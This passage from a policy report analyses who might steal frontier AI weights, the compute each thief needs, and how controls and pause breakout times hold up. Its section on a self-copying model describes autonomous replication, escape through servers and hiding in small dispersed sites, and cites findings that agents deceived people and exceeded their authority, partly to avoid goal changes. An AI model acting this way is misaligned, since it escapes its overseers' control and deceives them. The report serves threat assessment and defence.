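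Record-keeping also varies. Anthropic collects identity documents in some circumstances. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though some customers can arrange for it to keep none of their content. Google normally keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. If investigators took four months to discover a theft, the logs from the first weeks after it could already be gone.

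Most of the 15 apply when a customer uses a model that the provider runs. Someone who rents bare chips and loads stolen weights also supplies the serving software, which would contain the token counts, output filters and readable reasoning. The provider then sees little more than the account, the location and the amount of hardware, and its main remaining power is to end the rental.

Ansari also tested the mechanisms against 12 kinds of opponent, each combining one of three levels of capability with one of four roles: the developer, the organisation that runs the model, its users, and people who modify it. Signed records of agents' tool use have the widest coverage and are adequate against five of the 12. Account identity and request tracing is adequate against two, partly effective against two, inadequate against two, and irrelevant to the other six.

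No mechanism is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, because the state can falsify its logs, misreport which model it is using and interfere with attestation. Checks by cloud providers would therefore do almost nothing to stop a government that has stolen a rival's weights and has its own data centres.

Private thieves are in a weaker position if they rent hardware. They can train away the model's built-in safeguards, and Ansari finds that this defeats the parts of enforcement that depend on the model's own behaviour. Controls outside the model can survive because the thief does not own the machine. A cloud company that discovers what its customer is doing can close the account, keep the records for the police and warn other providers.

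## Threat models of who steals weights and what they could do

A control that stops one thief may not stop another, because thieves have different aims and different numbers of chips. A threat model describes a possible attacker's aims, resources and methods so that defenders can check whether a control would hinder that attacker. Four types of holder cover most cases of stolen weights: a criminal or terrorist group, a state with few AI chips, a state with many, and the model itself, if it copies its weights to hardware that its developer doesn't control.

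The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes closed models as attractive targets for everyone from amateur hackers to states. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, but research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. States are therefore the most likely thieves. Criminals may be more likely to get the weights after someone else leaks or sells them.

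### Harms that need few copies and harms that need many

A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs good answers to a limited number of questions, and an attack on one company's network might take a few agents. Other harms, including those from attacks on thousands of organisations at once, faster AI research and economic competition, grow with the number of copies of the model running.

The table gives rough hardware needs for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The workloads are guesses. The low end of each range assumes the output per chip of DeepSeek's own service, and the high end assumes the middle estimate of output per chip for a thief with 16 chips.

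| Use | Assumed workload | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| One very hard question | 10 million tokens | 16, for about 70 minutes |
| Disinformation campaign | 100,000 posts of 60 tokens | 16, for about 40 minutes |
| Mass cyberattacks | 10,000 targets a day, one agent each | 200 to 1,400 |
| AI research | 10,000 agents working continuously | 200 to 1,400, plus chips for experiments |
| Economic competition | 10 million workers using 100,000 tokens a day each | 11,000 to 76,000 |

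The experiments could easily need more chips than the research agents do. DeepSeek's training of V3 alone occupied 2,048 chips for about eight weeks.

For harms that need few copies of the model, the main uncertainty is how much the model helps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI risks in biology, reports mixed evidence. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone in planning a biological threat. A RAND exercise also found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. But both tests used models far weaker than those of 2026. The review also describes agents that beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work.

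Someone with a good plan still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If a stolen model did supply the missing knowledge, a cap of 16 chips would not prevent it from doing so. Governments would then have to rely on keeping the weights secret or controlling access to the materials.

### What criminals can do with little compute

RAND researcher Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated how much hardware criminals and propagandists need for several kinds of digital attack. Puri first collected test scores for more than 5,000 open models on Hugging Face, and found that the model size needed to score 35% on a set of six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year.

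Puri then studied past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake images. One was a campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 automated posts around the Brexit referendum. For each case, Puri listed the text, images and audio that an attacker would have to generate, and measured the work on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri ran repeated simulations, varying details such as model size and post length, to get a range instead of a single figure.

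For every campaign, one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could cover a large part of the range of estimates. Ten V100s would exceed the high estimate for every campaign, and Puri found that such a cluster would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. The ten V100s together have an arithmetic speed between that of one H100 and two.

The simulations measure the cost of producing the material, not whether it would deceive anyone. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough for every campaign, although in one experiment he cites, a 7-billion-parameter model was more politically persuasive than a human control group. The Brexit campaign also took place years before modern language models, so a shortage of computing evidently did not hold such campaigns back.

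Lowering the limit on chips would not solve this. Puri also measured ordinary workloads, including predicting protein structures and training a recommendation system, and each needed more computing than any of the attacks. An attacker could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with the computing needed for one typical biomedical experiment.

Puri grants that limits on computing still prevent attackers from scaling up threats such as mass surveillance and swarms of drones. But he argues that a larger campaign doesn't always do more harm, citing the Brexit campaign, which was modest in size and which observers think influenced a major political event.

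Anyone can attempt these attacks with free models, so a criminal group would gain more by using stolen weights for work that small models do badly, such as finding new flaws in well-defended software. About a hundred agents running on sixteen chips could be enough for that, and renting the chips would not trigger the American licensing rules.

### Why selling access pays badly

Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short, informal essay, goes through the possible motives and argues that the most obvious one, selling access to the model, is weak. The thief would be competing with the company that made the model, which has more chips and far more customers to spread its costs across.

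If both companies pay $2 an hour for each chip, the earlier estimates imply that a thief whose 16 H100s generate 210 million tokens a day pays about $3.70 per million tokens. DeepSeek, with hundreds of chips working together, pays about 50 cents. Even if the thief had stolen an unreleased model, Banerjee expects the developer would release its best model and undercut the thief.

Selling the weights themselves might bring in more. Banerjee suggests that another government might pay over $100 million, but doubts the weights are worth that much while open-weight models trail by only a few months. A pause would weaken this objection by stopping most new open-weight models.

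A thief can learn a model's structure from its weights, but little about how to train a similar one. An exception would be a model trained on its developer's internal research documents, because the thief could ask it about them.

Banerjee sees more value in using an unreleased model to speed up the thief's own AI research. If the model made research five times as fast, a country that was behind could do a year's work in about ten weeks and perhaps overtake the leader. Speeding up research this way requires many agents and many experiments, so limits on chips would hinder it far more than they would hinder fraud.

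Finally, someone might publish the weights because they believe AI should be open. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to do this because publishing the weights would reveal the theft and damage the state's relations with the victim's government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that whoever has the weights could remove the model's safeguards and distribute the altered version. Even a thief with no chips could therefore supply the model to people who have them.

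### A state with few chips

A state can have excellent hackers but very few AI chips. It might want a stolen model for spying, cyberattacks, weapons research or surveillance of its own citizens. A thousand H100s would support a great deal of this work, and most states could afford them. The obstacle is finding a supplier, so export controls constrain such a state more than any other holder of stolen weights, even though chips have been smuggled in recent years.

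This state is also likely to be outside a pause agreement. In a post about such states, MIRI argues that an agreement can succeed without every country, as long as its members include those that control advanced chip manufacturing. Members would refuse to sell outsiders chips or chipmaking machines, and would prevent them from renting computing power in members' data centres. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. MIRI expects that countries without many chips could then neither finish a leading training run in a reasonable time nor run the best existing models at a competitive cost.

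MIRI would also encourage countries to join by letting members use the coalition's monitored clusters for beneficial work and having richer members help pay poorer members' costs. It would be illegal for citizens of member countries to help with banned research abroad, to discourage experts from moving to a country outside the agreement.

These measures are better suited to stopping training than inference. A high cost per token matters to a state that wants to compete in the world market for AI services, but an intelligence agency can accept it. Chip failures would also reduce a state's capacity slowly. A state that started with 10,000 H100s and lost a tenth of its remaining chips each year would still have about 3,500 after ten years, enough to run nearly 180,000 copies of R1 at DeepSeek's rate. The coalition's strongest measures, which MIRI reserves for attempts to build superintelligence,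 might not apply to a state that used a stolen model for espionage.

Theft also gives members less warning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers an outsider that is well behind until it acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12 months. During that time, members could see the building going up and prepare. A state with stolen weights can skip the training run and start using the model in a much smaller building.

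*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why small data centres are hard to find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, which look odd on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

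### A state with many chips

A state that already has hundreds of thousands of AI chips gets the most from stolen weights, because it can use the weights for everything in the table above. It could have thousands of agents working on AI research, give the model to its companies and armed forces, and run large cyber operations, all at the same time. Export controls would come too late to affect the chips it already has, and it doesn't need to rent from foreign cloud providers.

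How much a thief gains from stolen weights depends on how far behind it is. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could wipe out "potentially years" of a country's technological advantage, but Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months. A lead of years is more plausible if the thief takes an unreleased model or if a pause keeps everyone else from catching up.

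If the state has joined the pause, inspectors could look for a stolen model in its declared data centres, but it would have room to cheat because accounting for every chip's time is difficult. It might prefer to use an undeclared site. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced.

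A million chips is only a rough upper bound on what one state could hide, and most of those chips probably belong to ordinary small owners. But if a government conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that it holds 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The upper end of that range could run millions of copies of R1. Of the three controls, only encrypted weights would hinder such a government much, and only until its spies got a decrypted copy.

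### A model that copies itself

The fourth holder is the AI system itself, which would not need a human thief. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes autonomous replication as a combination of abilities to earn money, acquire computing power, install copies of itself and adapt to obstacles. It is unclear why a system would do this, but it might be trying to finish a task that people had interrupted or to avoid changes to its goals.

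Small models can already do some of these things. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model running on a single A100 chip, succeeded in 33% of the attempts that it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

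Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts, but it was copying the weights of an open Qwen model. It had no access to its own weights, which were on Anthropic's servers. To escape, a closed model would first have to break into the system that stores its weights. If the developer encrypted the weights and decrypted them only inside a trusted execution environment, the model's tools would have no readable file to copy.

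The test was also much easier than a real attack. Air and colleagues told the models which server to attack, and that server had a single flaw and none of the usual defences. Few servers connected to the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would probably be finding ones that are also vulnerable.

A leading model would need more hardware than Qwen did. If its weights filled three terabytes, it would need five servers with eight H100s each, renting for $58,000 to $117,000 a month in total. Whoever ran the model could spread the servers over several sites so that none held more than 16 chips. If each site had to pass on 33 kilobytes of intermediate results per token, a connection carrying one gigabyte a second could handle about 30,000 tokens a second. Each answer would be slow because every token would have to pass through each site in turn, and the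 traffic between sites might help inspectors find them.

In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied this threat under the name "rogue replication". It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. The researchers disagreed about whether agents that were weak in other ways would ever get beyond 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The cost of renting chips might not be enough to stop them. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year would cost between $175 million and $350 million at the prices used earlier. That is 6% to 12% of the $2.9 billion in losses to business email scams that the FBI counted in 2023, according to Puri. But human criminals already compete for that money, and someone would have to accept a very large payment from an unknown customer.

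Governments could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the world's chips, even if they could not find and shut down every agent. Large orders attract attention, and manufacturers and cloud providers would be more careful about whom they supplied as rogue agents became a known danger. A larger population of agents would also leave more evidence. However, people have bought huge numbers of chips, including gaming cards, without any record of where they are now. Agents could buy these through paid intermediaries or false companies. If they worked in small, isolated groups, the police might find one group without finding the rest.

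A pause would help rogue agents, like anyone else who holds the weights, by keeping their model competitive. But governments that could enforce a pause would already have found many of the world's chips, and could use the same powers to deny rogue agents hardware.

METR's more recent work deals with an earlier stage, before weights have escaped. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR studied whether the companies' agents could launch a "rogue deployment", in which agents work without people knowing about it or having allowed it, and whether they would have a reason and a chance to do so. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very robust.

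METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that the agents could not have hidden a sizable deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. The agents often deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete hard tasks, but METR knew of none that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial tests.

These conclusions do not apply directly to escaped weights. Investigators can turn off a company's own computers, but they would first have to find any outside computers running escaped weights. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and its assessment ended before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

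Despite this, companies now give the threat lower priority in their policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, then removed it in two steps, in 2024 and 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

### Which controls would bind

| Holder | Likely aims | Hardware | Limits on chips | Encrypted weights and licensed chips | Customer checks |
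|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal or terrorist group | Fraud, extortion, help with one attack | One small server to about 16 H100s | Restrict the number of agents, but not a single use | Encryption works unless the group gets a decrypted copy; licences might exempt small clusters | Weak, because the rental looks ordinary |
| State with few chips | Spying, cyberattacks, surveillance, weapons research | Hundreds to a few thousand | The strongest control, weakened by smuggling | Licences would disable newer smuggled chips, but not old ones | Useful for large rentals; front companies could evade them |
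| State with many chips | AI research, economic and military competition | Tens of thousands or more | Little effect without inspections | Encryption makes theft harder; the state could run unlicensed chips | Almost none |
| The model itself | Unclear; perhaps to keep running | One or two chips for a small model, about 40 for a large one | Limit growth, but not survival | Encryption could prevent escape; licences would limit where it could run | Useful, because it needs an account and a way to pay |

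The holders in the table can also pass the weights on. A state might steal a model for its own research and then lose it to a criminal who bribes an official. Governments would then face both, and a control chosen with the state in mind might do nothing to stop the criminal.

### What threat models cannot establish

A threat model can show that an attack is possible with certain resources, but not how likely it is. There are no documented thefts of closed frontier models, so it is hard to estimate how often each kind of thief would succeed, or to judge whether a thief would have the skill to run the model well.

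Counting agents does not measure damage either. Ten thousand agents might each find a different serious software flaw, or they might all find the same one. Defenders may also have agents, and more chips to run them on. An estimate of the damage would have to account for how quickly defenders could fix the flaws attackers found.

Some of the evidence is also weaker than its precise figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents for reliable detection rests on one analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. METR let companies withdraw from its assessment without public notice, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions. Its evidence about AI agents' goals comes from models that were mostly doing their assigned work, so it may reveal little about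 the goals of a model that has escaped.

### Breakout time

Governments can plan for a theft without knowing how likely it is, if they can estimate how long they would have to respond. Nuclear inspectors use breakout time for this. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could notice a violation and act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, applied the term to AI and warned that breakout times could be very short once AI can automate AI research, even for a group with limited computing power.

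A September 2026 proposal for an enforceable pause based the pause on breakout time. Governments would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capability, rather than freezing it at its current level. The proposal defines dangerous capability as AI's ability to improve itself without human help or to enable an attack with a biological weapon. The two-to-three-year target is deliberately generous because the estimate could easily be wrong, and the proposal aims for an actual breakout time of at least one year.

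The regime could lengthen breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by limiting each owner to fewer chips. Permitting a stronger model but halving the chip limit might leave breakout time unchanged. The proposal would require destroying the weights of even some current models, including GPT-6, because they could help a violator too much.

A theft would undermine this plan. Stolen weights would let a violator outside the leading companies start from the best model the pause permits, or from a better one that a company never released, instead of the best open-weight model. Destroying weights would no longer fix this, because the thief would keep a copy. The regime could then only limit chips, and the proposal would tighten those limits if someone released a model above the permitted level.

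Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, provides a way to estimate how much tightening that would take. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that agree to pause while one of them might secretly continue. In his model:

speed of progress = research productivity × (compute used for research)^0.5

The exponent means a researcher needs four times the compute to work twice as fast. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Research productivity rises tenfold over that range because better models help more with research.

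For a violator with a fixed amount of compute, this equation gives the following breakout times, in months, to reach a capability of 1. The first column of times assumes the violator has the compute that Gan gives the leading developer at the start.

| Starting capability | Same compute as the leader | A quarter as much | A hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 63 | 317 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 15 | 76 |
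| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 21 |

Suppose the best open-weight model is at 0 and the stolen one is at 0.5. The theft cuts the breakout time from 32 months to 8. To restore it to 32 months, the regime would have to reduce the violator's compute to about a seventeenth. If progress were instead proportional to compute, reducing compute to a quarter would be enough.

Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario, so they are not forecasts. The equation sets no minimum cluster size, although someone with very few chips could not train a large model at all, so the longest times in the table are probably too short. But a violator who found a much more efficient training method could finish sooner than any of the times in the table.

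Breakout time also shrinks during a pause if the number of chips keeps growing. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After two years of pause, with compute doubling every six months, it needs only 5.7 months. A rival that begins with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months. Stealing the leader's model would remove the catch-up time, leaving only the time needed to get from that model to a dangerous one.

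Breakout time runs from the theft, so late discovery shortens the time left to respond. If the breakout time is eight months and the developer takes four to notice the theft, four remain. The MIRI draft would let the technical body lower the permitted cluster size immediately in an emergency, but inspectors would still have to find the chips and move them. The draft allows 120 days for the first such search, which would use up the remaining four months. To have time to respond, regulators would therefore have to set chip limits as if someone had already stolen the best model.
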